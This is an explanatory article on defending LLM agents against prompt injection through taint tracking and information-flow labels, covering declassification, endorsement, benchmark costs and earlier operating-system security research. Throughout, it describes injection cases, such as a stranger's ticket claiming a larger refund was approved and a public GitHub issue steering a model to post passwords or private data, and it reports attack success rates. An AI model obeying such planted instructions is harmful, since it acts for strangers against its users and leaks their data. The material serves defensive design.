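# Declassification and recovery after untrusted input in LLM agent sessions

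## What does it mean for an agent session to be tainted?

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text. An LLM agent combines a model with a program that lets it act. The program gives the model a list of tools, such as a web browser, a mailbox search or a payment service, runs the ones the model calls and returns the results. Much of the text in those results comes from strangers, since anyone can post to a public bug tracker or send an email. A stranger can plant text there that makes the agent act on the stranger's wishes instead of the user's, an attack known as prompt injection.

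Some defences track where everything in a session came from. Once a session contains text from an untrusted source, the surrounding program marks the session as tainted and refuses to carry out consequential actions, such as tool calls that send money, run code or write to a database. The mark does not mean that an attack has happened, since an accurate bug report from an untrusted source taints a session as much as a malicious one. As usually defined, the mark never comes off by itself. The problem of safely restoring the session's ability to take consequential actions is often called "declassification".

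### The agent loop and prompt injection

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) models the history of an agent session as a list of messages, each tagged with a role: system (the developer's instructions), user, assistant (the model) or tool. The program adds the user's request to the list, then sends the whole list to the model along with descriptions of the tools. The model returns either a final answer or a request to call a tool with certain arguments. If it requests a tool call, the program makes the call, appends the result as a tool message and queries the model again, repeating until the model gives a final answer.

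The model never executes anything, so the program can always block an action. The model also processes the entire history at every query, so a web page fetched at the second step is still part of its input at the twentieth.

This example adapts one from *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system for recovering from blocked tool calls. A member of a company's support staff asks an agent to file a ticket from the public issue tracker under the right product component, chosen from a fixed list, and then refund the customer's last order. The agent has tools to read a ticket, set its component, look up an order and issue a refund. A stranger wrote the ticket, and below the bug report it might contain a sentence claiming that a manager has approved a much larger refund to a different account.

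Older software can prevent this kind of confusion. A database that uses parameterised queries never interprets a customer's input as a command, because the engine handles commands and data differently. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models have no equivalent fix, because a model only processes tokens and predicts the next one. The article calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In security jargon, a confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them.

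Models learn something from the role tags, but Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that a passage's style has more effect on which role the model perceives. They trained simple classifiers on a model's internal activations, using identical text wrapped in different role tags, so that the classifiers could pick up only the effect of the tag. They then ran the classifiers on an ordinary conversation about gardening. The classifiers gave passages written in the style of the model's own reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning under the correct tags, 83% with every tag removed, and 85% when the whole conversation was tagged as the user's words. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attackers' success rate rose from 2% where role confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

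Newer models resist stock attacks. Kravchenko and colleagues left AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, out of their tests because none of its injection templates worked on frontier models with no added defence. This is weaker evidence of security than it seems, because a fixed template tests whether a model recognises an attack it may have seen in training. Ye and colleagues point to human testers and adaptive attacks that approach 100% success against models with near-perfect benchmark scores.

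Taint tracking treats any model that has read a stranger's text as compromised, regardless of how well that model resists manipulation. David C cites a rule of thumb from an online exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, an agent that has just read a stranger's ticket can't issue refunds, because the stranger can't.

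*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three capabilities that are dangerous in combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. An agent that lacks any one of them can't be tricked into sending the user's secrets to an attacker. The trifecta covers only data theft, though. An attacker can trick an agent into issuing a fraudulent refund without stealing any secrets, which is one reason tracking systems keep separate records for trust and secrecy.

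### Labels and the context label

Information-flow control attaches labels to data, carries them through every computation and checks them before an action. The integrity part of a label records how far the data can be trusted. In the simplest version, it is either T (trusted) or U (untrusted), with T ⊑ U. The confidentiality part records who may read the data, often as a set of permitted readers. A label ranks higher when the data is less trusted or more secret, so a smaller set of readers ranks higher than a larger one that contains it.

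When a program combines two pieces of data, the result gets the join of their labels, written ⊔, which is the lowest label at least as high as both. For labels made of an integrity value *i* and a reader set *S*, the rule is

(*i*₁, *S*₁) ⊔ (*i*₂, *S*₂) = (*i*₁ ⊔ *i*₂, *S*₁ ∩ *S*₂),

where U ⊔ T = U. One untrusted ingredient makes the mixture untrusted, and only people who could read both originals may read it. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* works through a case with an inbox. Alex's agent reads an email from Priya containing early sales figures, with readers {Alex, Priya}, and another from Marco, with readers {Alex, Marco}. Anything the agent writes after that has the readers {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}. A reply to Marco would break the label, even though nobody attacked anything.

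Tools supply the labels. GitHub's tool server, for instance, can label issues and files from public repositories as public and untrusted, and those from private repositories as private and trusted. Somebody sets these policies in advance, and a wrong one undermines every decision that relies on it. For example, an employee can paste a stranger's text into a private repository, where it would be labelled trusted. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), which announced information-flow control for the company's Agent Framework, warned that a tool nobody had labelled would count as trusted. The framework's documentation describes the safer default, under which unlabelled tool output counts as untrusted.

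The context label is the join of the labels of every message in the history:

ℓ(context) = ℓ(*m*₁) ⊔ ℓ(*m*₂) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(*m*ₙ).

Each time a message *m* arrives, the program replaces the session's current label ℓ with ℓ ⊔ ℓ(*m*), so it doesn't need to recompute the label from scratch. A session is tainted when the integrity part of its label is U.

Everything the model produces then receives the context label, including its requests for tool calls. This is crude, because the model may have ignored the ticket completely when it chose its next step. But nobody can yet tell from a model's output which parts of its input influenced it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the propagation of labels through LLMs an open problem and says the only safe assumption currently is that the output carries the union of all the input labels.

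### The two standard checks

Before each tool call, the program compares labels with a policy. Costa and colleagues set out two basic policies, and most later systems use some version of them.

The first protects integrity by allowing a consequential action only if the decision to take it came from a trusted context. Formally, the join of the tool call's label and its arguments' labels must have integrity T. In a plain agent loop, the call and all its arguments inherit the context label, so one untrusted message anywhere in the history makes the check fail.

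The second check protects confidentiality. If a call sends data to a set of recipients *R*, and the data's label allows the readers *S*, then every recipient must be a permitted reader (*R* ⊆ *S*). An attacker can still influence the agent, but can't make it send data to anyone who wasn't already allowed to read it.

Systems differ in how they combine the two checks. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma et al., 2026) applies the first check to consequential actions in general, but lets a tool that sends data outward run if it passes either one. The reasoning is that if no stranger has influenced the session, the user presumably wanted any private data released. Requiring both checks is stricter and would also catch the model's own mistakes.

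The timing of label checks also matters, because a single tool may both read and send data. Kravchenko and colleagues describe one that opens a confidential ledger and emails it to an outside recipient in a single call. A program that checks only the context label before the call will allow it, because the context doesn't contain anything secret yet. Their fix is to join the context label with the label that the tool is declared to contribute, and to check the result before the tool runs.

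Neither check depends on the model detecting an attack. In Microsoft's worked example of its framework, a malicious public issue leads the model to open a file of passwords and try to post the contents as a public comment. The program allows the read, which raises the context label to private, and the second check then blocks the comment.

### Tracing the support agent

The support agent needs a policy for each tool. Suppose the company lets the agent read tickets and look up orders in any context. It also lets the agent set the component in any context, because it assumes a wrong choice only sends a ticket to the wrong team. The refund is a consequential action and falls under the first check.

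| Step | Event | Label of the new text | Context label afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | System message and staff member's request | (T, everyone) | (T, everyone) |
| 2 | The ticket tool returns the public ticket | (U, everyone) | (U, everyone) |
| 3 | The model picks "billing"; the component tool confirms | (U, everyone) | (U, everyone) |
| 4 | The order tool returns the customer's order | (U, support staff) | (U, support staff) |
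| 5 | The model requests the refund | (U, support staff) | No call: the first check fails |

The order at step 4 comes from the company's own database. It is labelled untrusted only because the call that fetched it was made in a tainted session, and Costa and colleagues join the label of a call into the label of its result. Microsoft's framework can let such a record keep the value T. The context label is the same in both cases because the ticket is still in the history.

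The refund at step 5 may be correct, since the staff member asked for it and the amount matches the order. The program can't distinguish it from a refund that the ticket's author manipulated the model into requesting, because both would arrive as the same kind of request from the same context. The program would have allowed the call if the agent had looked up the order and issued the refund before opening the ticket.

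The company could also have counted every database write as consequential, which would have stopped the session earlier, at step 3. In the original version from Kravchenko and colleagues, reading the issue in the main session blocks all later writes to internal databases.

### Why the label stays up

The agent cannot regain trust by reading something reassuring, such as the customer's clean record or a note from the manager. By the definition of the join, ℓ ⊑ ℓ ⊔ ℓ(*m*) for any next message *m*, so adding a message either leaves the context label unchanged or raises it. Kravchenko and colleagues, whose labels are ordered in the opposite direction, prove more generally that if a call fails because the context is too untrusted, or because a recipient may not read the data, no further reads will unblock it. They also show that the label can rise only a limited number of times, because each rise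 lowers the trust level or removes at least one reader. With five possible readers and two levels of trust, the limit is six. After that, the label stays the same and the session can continue indefinitely with the actions it is still allowed to take.

The program also cannot rely on the model to say whether the ticket was harmless. The model would compute its answer from a history that includes the ticket, so the answer is itself untrusted. If the ticket's author can persuade the model to issue a refund, they can presumably persuade it to call the ticket harmless. The model would also have to judge who is really speaking in the text, and Ye and colleagues found that judgement unreliable. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026), which deals with injected text that spreads from one agent to another, states that the model cannot clear tainted content and regains its powers only after a context reset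 or through some procedure outside the model.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) builds this rule into a small programming language for agents, which includes an operation that relabels untrusted data as trusted. The interpreter also keeps a label for the decisions that led to the current line of code. If the model wrote that code, this label starts as the context label of the conversation that produced it. The relabelled value gets the join of its new label and the interpreter's label. Code from a tainted conversation therefore cannot use the operation to make data trusted, because the result is T ⊔ U, which is U. In the paper's own agent, the model may use the operation only in code it writes before seeing any outside data.

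### Endorsement and declassification

Relabelling untrusted data as trusted is called endorsement. Declassification, strictly, means relabelling secret data so that more people may read it. They act on different halves of the label, and Garby and colleagues prove that in their language endorsement cannot be turned into a leak of secrets, however an attacker chooses the untrusted inputs. (The proof is a form of noninterference, the requirement that protected inputs make no difference to what an observer sees.)

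Writers on agents often use "declassification" to cover endorsement as well. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* uses the term for clearing untrusted taint, and lists validation by fixed rules, signed verification and explicit approval as ways to do it. The support agent lacks endorsement at step 5. Its refund reveals nothing to anyone, so widening the set of readers would not help. If the agent were instead to quote the customer's order in a public reply on the ticket, the obstacle would be the restriction on who may read the order, and the company would have to decide whether to release the details.

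Endorsing untrusted data and declassifying private data require different judgements. Kolluri and colleagues let their agent ask the user to endorse a piece of untrusted data, and the session then continues as trusted. They considered a similar request for declassification but chose to ask the user about each call instead, because whether private data should be released depends so much on the situation.

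Endorsement can have the effect of declassification, even when the two terms are kept apart. Under the rule that allows an outgoing message if it passes either check, endorsing the ticket would restore the trusted context. The policy would then allow the public reply quoting the order, even though the order would still be labelled "support staff only".

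## What does permanent taint cost the user?

Once the support agent has read the ticket, the staff member can still refund the customer, either by approving that one call or by issuing the refund without the agent. Approving a call doesn't lower the context label, though, so under permanent taint every later refund in the same session needs its own approval. If nobody is around to approve a call, the agent can't finish the task that needs it.

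### Counting approvals and finished tasks

In February 2026 Kolluri and colleagues proposed two metrics that cover both costs. They start from a trace *τ*, the sequence of tool calls an agent makes while working on a task. Some of those calls comply with the information-flow policy, and *v*(*τ*) is the number that don't. Each of these needs a person's approval. The human-approval load (they call it "HITL load", for "human in the loop") adds up these calls over the tasks the agent completes:

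load = Σ *v*(*τ*ᵢ), summed over every task *i* that *τ*ᵢ completes.

The second metric is the task completion rate with at most *k* interventions. For *n* tasks,

TCR@*k* = (1/*n*) × (number of tasks *i* that *τ*ᵢ completes with *v*(*τ*ᵢ) ≤ *k*).

TCR@0 is the share of tasks the agent finishes with no human help. TCR@∞ is the share it finishes with unlimited approvals, which equals the completion rate that benchmarks usually report.

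To measure these, Kolluri and colleagues run the agent without attacks, allow every call, and then count the calls that would have needed approval. They exclude failed tasks from the load because the agent mostly repeated calls that broke the policy in those tasks, and a real user would have noticed and stopped it.

Here are five invented traces for the support agent. Assume that refunds and account changes are its only consequential actions.

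| Invented task | Completed? | Consequential calls | Of these, made after reading a ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise the open tickets | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Refund an order, then read the ticket | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| Read a ticket, then refund the order | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Read a ticket naming three orders, refund each | Yes | 3 | 3 |
| Read a ticket, then repair an account | No | 5 | 5 |

With taint tracking, only the calls in the last column need approval. The load is 0 + 0 + 1 + 3 = 4, since the failed task doesn't count. TCR@0 is 2/5, or 40%, TCR@1 is 60% and TCR@3 is 80%. An agent without tracking can't distinguish the safe refunds from the risky ones, so a careful company would require approval for all of them. Its load is 5 and its TCR@0 is 20%. Tracking saved one approval, for the refund that came before the stranger's text.

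### Losses on AgentDojo

Most of the published figures come from AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates four environments: an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and a Slack messaging account. It has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill described in a file, each with a function that checks whether the agent completed it. Another 36 tasks are attacker goals, and the benchmark plants the attacker's text in data that the agent will read.

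AgentDojo doesn't come with security labels, so Costa and colleagues added their own. They treated a data field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks targets it. If one attack is placed in an email body, every email body is untrusted. They chose this rule to get a clear baseline. A real company could label less strictly, for example by trusting sender addresses that its mail server has authenticated.

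They then ran GPT-4o, a 2024 model, in an ordinary agent loop with and without policy checks. Nothing in this loop could clear taint or keep it out of the history. These are the completion rates without attacks, published in 2025:

| Environment | No checks | With checks |
|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% |

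The plain average of the four falls from 84% to 42%, but the checks stopped all the attacks. Costa and colleagues counted 152 attacks that genuinely succeeded without the checks.

Travel did not have this loss because many of its tasks use tools that the policy allows in a tainted session, as long as no private data leaks. Banking tasks often tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. Reading the file taints the session, so the checks then block the payment. The loss therefore depends heavily on which actions somebody has declared consequential.

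Costa and colleagues reviewed the failures of their more elaborate agent and judged that most were the policy working as intended. Some were avoidable. In one Slack task, the agent tainted its context by fetching the list of channels, although the user had already named the channel.

### Was the comparison fair?

According to Kolluri and colleagues, earlier work reported losses of up to 30% for deterministic defences on AgentDojo, but they argue that the comparison was unfair. The earlier studies gave the defended agent no approvals, so every blocked call stayed blocked, while the undefended agent could take any action, as if it had unlimited approvals. In Kolluri and colleagues' notation, the studies compared TCR@0 for the defended agent with TCR@∞ for the undefended one.

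Real products usually ask the user before some actions, unlike the undefended agent. GitHub Copilot Chat in Visual Studio Code, for instance, runs read-only tools without asking but asks before other calls. Kolluri and colleagues therefore compared two versions of a basic agent, one that asks before every consequential action and one that asks only when a call fails the label checks. They used models from 2024 and 2025.

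| Model | Completed with unlimited approvals (both versions) | Completed with none, no tracking | Completed with none, tracking | Approval load, without and with tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.2% | 28.0% | 38.4% | 59.4 → 39.4 |
| o3-mini | 62.5% | 24.3% | 35.5% | 48.2 → 32.4 |
| o4-mini | 70.1% | 32.8% | 42.5% | 48.6 → 34.6 |
| GPT-5 | 72.3% | 35.1% | 43.4% | 52.0 → 40.4 |

The older comparison, between the first and third columns of percentages, shows a loss of 27 to 34 points. Comparing the second and third columns, where neither agent gets approvals, shows a gain of 8 to 11 points. Tracking also cuts the approval load by a factor of up to 1.5, with no change in the tasks completed.

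The model's capability makes little difference because the checks depend only on labels. The gap between unlimited approvals and none is 29 points for GPT-5 and 27 for o3-mini. This gap narrows if the agent can see the labels and plan around them, as in Prudentia, an agent that Kolluri and colleagues built to ask for endorsement.

Whether their comparison is right depends on what the user would otherwise do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 user reports about coding agents, and 80 involve people who had switched on automatic approval. They accepted the risk because the alternative was answering hundreds of prompts per session. These users already run the undefended agent without approvals, so moving to strict tracking would feel like the full 29-point loss. In exchange, they would get protection from attacks, which completion rates on benign tasks don't measure.

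Label checks can replace approvals meant to stop attacks. But as Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge, a company that also wants a person to catch the model's own mistakes will have to keep requiring approvals.

If a blocked call is never allowed, the task usually fails. *TACT-Bench* (2026) reports results for a guard that blocks calls in a similar way to taint tracking, but does so to enforce a checklist of required steps. Over 1,242 benign episodes, the guard delayed 175 authorised calls until the agent completed a missing step, such as getting explicit confirmation, and never allowed another 147. Those 147 calls fell in 101 episodes, of which 100 failed. Total failures rose by 83, from 91 without the guard to 174 with it, so these 100 failed episodes more than account for the increase.

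### When the planner stays clean

The loss can remain even if the planner never reads any untrusted text. CaMeL, a defence from 2025, takes roughly this approach. A model writes a program from the user's request, and the program then handles the untrusted data. The data still keeps its labels, and the policy checks the arguments of each call as well as the decision to make it.

In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, the July 2026 version of their LLMbda paper, Garby, Gordon and Sands reran CaMeL three times on each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. With GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, CaMeL completed 32 of 48 runs with its policy checks off and 18 with them on. With MiMo-v2.5, completed runs fell from 34 to 18. The checks roughly halved completions in both cases, but the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at more than 20 points either way. The paper also cites a similar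 drop for TypeGuard, a defence written in Haskell, which completed 15 of 21 Slack tasks with its policies off and 8 with them on.

TypeGuard observes that many tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit". For example, a user who asks an agent to pay the bill in a file wants the file to determine the amount and the recipient. If the file is untrusted, a strict policy blocks the payment unless someone vouches for the contents.

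Garby and colleagues also ran a more controlled test on their own agent, changing only whether it could endorse data. Without endorsement, completed runs fell from 36 to 30 out of 48 with Qwen3.7-plus, and from 31 to 26 with MiMo-v2.5. They trace the drop to three tasks that require reading a file and acting on it. The loss of 10 to 13 percentage points is much smaller than CaMeL's, but their agent enforces only a subset of CaMeL's policies.

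### What short tasks miss

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) calculates that AgentDojo's tasks take 3.49 steps on average, and that only 6 of the 97 require the agent to change its plan along the way. If the consequential action is the last step, taint can block only that action, and the benchmark doesn't include what the user would have asked for next. Every task also starts without taint. *MemLineage* (2026), which proposes labels that persist in an agent's memory, points out that the system from Costa and colleagues erases its labels at the end of each run. In one continuing session, the second request would inherit the taint from the first.

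A simple calculation shows why length matters. Suppose each tool result has a probability *p* of being untrusted, independently of the others. The agent chooses its *j*-th call in a clean context with probability (1 − *p*)^(*j*−1), so over *n* calls the expected number it chooses in a clean context is

(1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*) / *p*.

If each call has a probability *p* = 0.1 (an invented figure) of bringing in untrusted material, then in a session of 4 calls the agent chooses 3.4 of them on average in a clean context, or 86%. In a session of 20 calls it chooses 8.8, or 44%, and in a session of 100 calls it chooses 10, or 10%. This average can never exceed 1/*p*, or ten calls here, however long the session runs. Real agents read untrusted material in clusters, so their numbers would differ.

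Short tasks also seem to need few approvals. In *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), agents finished all 97 benign AgentDojo tasks with an average of 0.75 approval prompts each, although the approvers were simulated. Kolluri and colleagues give an example closer to office work, in which an email lists ten chores that each need a consequential action. If the agent reads the email and nothing clears the taint, the user has to approve ten calls.

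Li and colleagues built a harder benchmark, also called AgentDyn, with 60 tasks that average 7.1 steps. In every task, the agent must adjust its plan and follow at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page's request to log in first. CaMeL completed none of the tasks with any of the four models in the main results, which date from 2024 and 2025. Without a defence, three of those models completed between 52% and 60% of the tasks, and the fourth, Llama 3.3 70B, completed 10%.

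This result is better evidence about fixed plans than about taint, because CaMeL's program can't adapt to what it finds. Li and colleagues told the agents not to ask for confirmation, so the comparison has the imbalance that Kolluri and colleagues criticised. Allowing approvals probably wouldn't have improved CaMeL's result much, though, because a person can't approve a call that the program never makes.

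AgentDojo has also become a poor measure of the benefits of tracking. Li and colleagues think that many newer models, including the GPT-5 and Claude 4 families, have probably trained on its standard attack. They use the same attack in AgentDyn and describe the attacks there as relatively weak against the latest frontier models. If a model already resists the standard attack, strict tracking still lowers the completion rate but prevents little. Tracking can then appear to do only harm on this benchmark, even though a new attack might still succeed without it.

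### Longer sessions and gateways

There is less evidence on longer tasks. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated teams of agents sharing tasks of 4 to 20 tool calls, with no way to lower a label. The labels track secrecy, but they spread the same way trust labels do. They measured loss as the share of calls that either bring in sensitive data or run in a context that already contains it.

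Longer tasks widened the gap between most team layouts and an ideal one in which agents communicate directly and only when the task requires it. With 4 sensitive calls out of 20, a layout that routes everything through a central agent lost about 5 percentage points more than the ideal. Using more agents reduced the loss, as did giving the sensitive tools to a few specialised agents. But even the ideal layout lost some calls, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that better system design doesn't remove the need for a way to lower labels. They ran no language models and generated the tasks at random, so the trends are more informative than the sizes of the effects.

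Long sessions also seem to be more dangerous, which makes it harder to argue for relaxing the rule in them. In *ClawSafety* (2026), attacks on Claude Sonnet succeeded 50% of the time in 10-turn conversations and 77.5% of the time in 64-turn ones. For GPT-5.1, a model from November 2025, the rate rose from 75% to 95%. *ClawSafety* attributes the increase to the agent learning more about its colleagues and procedures over a longer conversation, which makes it more willing to follow instructions that appear to come from those colleagues.

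*AgentKernel* (2026) calls session-wide taint sound but "unusable" because one untrusted web excerpt taints the session's entire memory. It labels individual memory items instead.

*Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026), a master's thesis at Brown University, takes the session-wide approach with a system called SAMOS. It runs in a gateway between the agent and servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. A developer or administrator rates the confidentiality of what each tool reads and where it writes, each as high or low. The gateway keeps a label for the whole session and updates it after each call.

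Ntousakis tests SAMOS on a known attack against GitHub's tool server. A user asks an agent to deal with the issues in a public repository, and one issue contains instructions to read all the author's repositories and add personal information to a public file. SAMOS marks the session as public when the agent reads the issues, then blocks the agent from reading a private repository.

The SAMOS policy is stricter than Microsoft's framework, which lets the agent read the private repository and blocks only a public comment that would leak its contents. Under SAMOS, a maintainer who has opened a public issue can't have the agent look for a related fix in a private repository, even if the agent would never publish anything. The labels are also too coarse for a tool that reads both public and private repositories. No single label is correct, so the tool must either report the confidentiality of each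 result or be split in two. The thesis tests only this attack, not ordinary sessions, so it doesn't estimate how often users would run into the block.

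## What did earlier security research say about lowering a label safely?

Operating-system researchers encountered permanent taint decades before LLM agents existed. In their systems, a program that read untrusted data permanently lost privileges, which broke ordinary software. Programming-language researchers later studied which exceptions are safe, first for releasing secrets and then for trusting data.

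### Labels that only rise

The join rule goes back to Dorothy Denning's 1976 paper *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*. Denning gave every piece of data a security class and arranged the classes in a lattice, an ordering in which any two classes have a join. Information may flow from class *a* to class *b* only if *a* ⊑ *b*.

The ordering of labels is transitive, so a chain of permitted flows can't add up to a forbidden one. Stanford lecture slides give the example of a policy that forbids user data from reaching the internet. Any program that reads the data must have a label at least as high, so ℓ(data) ⊑ ℓ(program). If the program could also send to the internet, then ℓ(program) ⊑ ℓ(internet), and by transitivity ℓ(data) ⊑ ℓ(internet), which contradicts the policy. This holds even if the program is malicious, so nobody has to inspect it. Agent systems rely on the same reasoning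 when they treat the model as a black box.

Kenneth Biba's 1977 report for the research organisation MITRE, *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems*, applied similar rules to trust. Under Biba's strict policy, each process (a running program) has a fixed trust level and may not read anything less trusted. *Self-revocation Free Downgrading (SRFD)*, a project page from Stony Brook University's Secure Systems Lab, lists two drawbacks of this policy: somebody has to choose the right level in advance, and some safe operations are blocked.

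Biba's low-water-mark policy lets a process read anything and adjusts its label afterwards. With labels that rise as trust falls, the two rules are:

- After reading a file, the process has the label ℓ(process) ⊔ ℓ(file).
- The process may write to a file only if ℓ(process) ⊑ ℓ(file).

The name comes from Biba's opposite ordering, in which trusted data ranks highest and a process drops to the level of the least trusted file it has read. A session's context label follows the same rule, except that the session reads messages instead of files.

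Trust isn't an exact mirror of secrecy. Purdue University's *Integrity*, a lecture on Biba's model, points out that a process can't leak a secret it hasn't read, but it can produce bad data without reading any. So if a model invents a refund amount in a session with no untrusted input, that amount still passes the label check.

### LOMAC and self-revocation

*LOMAC* (Fraser, 2001) brought the low-water-mark rule to standard Linux systems. LOMAC is a kernel module that treats system programs and configuration files as trusted, and ordinary users' files, downloads and the network as untrusted. When a trusted process reads something untrusted, LOMAC raises its label to untrusted, which Fraser calls demotion. After that, neither the process nor any process it starts can modify trusted files. LOMAC never restores a process's trust. It can't tell whether a program that has read untrusted data still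 works properly or an attacker has taken it over.

Programs became untrusted when they read untrusted data, and this broke ordinary commands. The mailing-list post *LWM (Was RFC: Requirements...)* (Fraser, 2000) describes running `ps auxw | less` on early prototypes. `ps` lists the running processes and sends the list through a pipe to `less`, which displays it. Both programs and the pipe started out trusted. `ps` then read some untrusted system information, became untrusted and could no longer write to the pipe, so `less` had nothing to display.

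Sze, Mital and Sekar (2014), in *Towards more usable information flow policies for contemporary operating systems*, call it self-revocation when a process loses access to files it already has open because of something it read. Most programs can cope when the system refuses to open a file, but they don't expect a later read or write to fail, so they may crash or leave a half-written file behind. An agent could cause similar damage if it changed a customer's account and then couldn't issue the matching refund.

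Fraser's first fix treated all the processes in a pipeline as one, so that they lost trust together and could still exchange data. It worked for commands typed at a terminal but caused problems for some scheduled jobs. The Stony Brook system does not let a process open an untrusted file if reading it would cut the process off from something it is using. An agent with the same rule would not open a stranger's ticket until it had finished a pending refund. Both fixes make losing privileges less disruptive, but neither restores them.

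Demotion was unacceptable for some programs, so LOMAC exempted a short list of them, including the system logger and the remote-login service that administrators use. Fraser acknowledged that an attacker who took over one of these programs while it was trusted could damage the trusted part of the system.

Li, Mao and Chen (2007), in *Usable Mandatory Integrity Protection for Operating Systems*, narrowed such exceptions. In their system, a remote-login service can read from the network without losing trust, but it still loses trust if it reads a contaminated file. They also explain why a process's history matters. A request to load new code into the kernel is legitimate if an administrator made it from a local terminal, but almost certainly an attack if it comes from a process that the file-transfer server started.

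LOMAC also included an early endorsement tool, a file-copying program called `lup`. An administrator could use it to move a downloaded software update into the trusted area, presumably after checking the update. The tool worked only when a trusted process started it, so a demoted process couldn't use it to have its own files treated as trusted.

### Noninterference and why useful programs break it

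Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced noninterference in 1982 as a precise definition of a system with no forbidden flows. In their model, one group of users doesn't interfere with another if the first group's actions don't affect what the second group sees.

The version for programs compares two runs. Write *s* ≈ *t* if two starting memories agree on all the data at or below some label ℓ. A deterministic program *P* satisfies noninterference if, for every ℓ,

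*s* ≈ *t* implies *P*(*s*) ≈ *P*(*t*).

If ℓ covers all public data, changing the secrets can't change any public result, and changing the untrusted inputs likewise can't change any trusted result if ℓ covers all trusted data.

A password checker can't satisfy this definition, because even a failed login reveals that the guess was wrong. Neither can a program that publishes the average of secret salaries, an example Sabelfeld and Sands add in *Declassification*, a survey that expands their 2005 workshop paper. The support agent breaks the integrity version when it sets a ticket's component, because a stranger's text then determines a field in the company's database.

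*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that replies to emailed meeting requests with its owner's availability. The owner wants the assistant to share this information, even with strangers, but doing so would violate noninterference.

Noninterference is compositional, meaning that secure parts combine into a secure whole. Cecchetti, Myers and Arden (2017) note in *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* that programs lose this guarantee once they can lower labels, so researchers have looked for weaker guarantees that still hold.

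### Four dimensions of a release

Sabelfeld and Sands sort declassification policies by what information the program releases, who controls the release, where in the system it happens and when. They suggest that the same dimensions apply to endorsement. Most of the examples below are theirs, but the order number is an addition.

| Dimension | Releasing a secret | Trusting untrusted data |
|---|---|---|
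| What | Publish the average salary but no individual salary | Trust the order number in a ticket but nothing else |
| Who | Only the owner may release the data | Untrusted data may not influence the decision to endorse |
| Where | Every release passes through one component | Data becomes trusted only at marked points in the code |
| When | Release a software key after payment | Trust a message after verifying its digital signature |

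A "what" policy can be stated exactly. Suppose a program may reveal whether a secret number is odd or even, but nothing more. Then for any two values *m* and *n* of the secret,

*m* mod 2 = *n* mod 2 implies *P*(*m*) = *P*(*n*).

If the program may reveal nothing, *P*(*m*) must equal *P*(*n*) for every *m* and *n*, which is noninterference again.

A policy that controls one dimension can fail on another. For example, a shop's policy might allow it to log four digits of a customer's card number. The policy limits how much each purchase reveals, but not who chooses the digits. An attacker who can choose them can request a different four each time and have all 16 after four purchases.

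### Principles for checking a policy

Sabelfeld and Sands also propose principles for testing whether a definition of safe release makes sense. In their examples, *h* is secret and *l* is public.

Semantic consistency requires that two programs get the same verdict if they behave identically and differ only in parts that contain no declassification. One earlier definition allowed a secret to be released only through a named function *f*. If *f* returns its input unchanged, `l := f(h)` and `l := h` do the same thing, but the definition accepted only the first.

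Conservativity requires that a program with no declassification counts as secure exactly when it satisfies noninterference. The program `if h > h then l := 0`, where `h` is secret and `l` is public, leaks nothing because its assignment never runs. A definition that relies on a type checker may still reject the program because the assignment to `l` is conditional on `h`, and this would violate conservativity.

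Monotonicity of release means that adding a declassification can't make a secure program insecure. One definition of security failed this requirement because it assumed that the attacker could see every declassification happen. For example, a program might run `l := l`, which does nothing, whether or not *h* equals 42. If a programmer marks that line as a declassification in only one case, the definition treats the mark itself as revealing information about *h*.

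The last of the four main principles, non-occlusion, is that a permitted release must not hide another leak. Sabelfeld and Sands test it on a naive policy that requires any two runs to look the same to the public unless one of them declassifies something. This policy satisfies the other three principles, but once a password checker has released its yes or no, the program can publish every other secret without violating the policy. An agent system would make the same mistake if approval for one refund also approved everything later in the session.

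If a policy fails one of the principles, Sabelfeld and Sands treat the failure as a sign of a possible vulnerability, which the designer should be able to explain. They don't require every policy to satisfy all the principles.

### When an attacker influences the release

Steve Zdancewic and Andrew Myers introduced robust declassification in 2001. Declassification is robust if an active attacker, who observes a program and changes its untrusted data, learns no more than a passive attacker, who only observes the program.

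Kanniwadi and Myers (2026), in *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm*, illustrate a violation with one line of code:

`p := u * s`

Here *p* is public, *s* is secret and *u* is an untrusted variable that starts at zero. A passive attacker always sees 0, but an active attacker can set *u* to 1 and read the secret.

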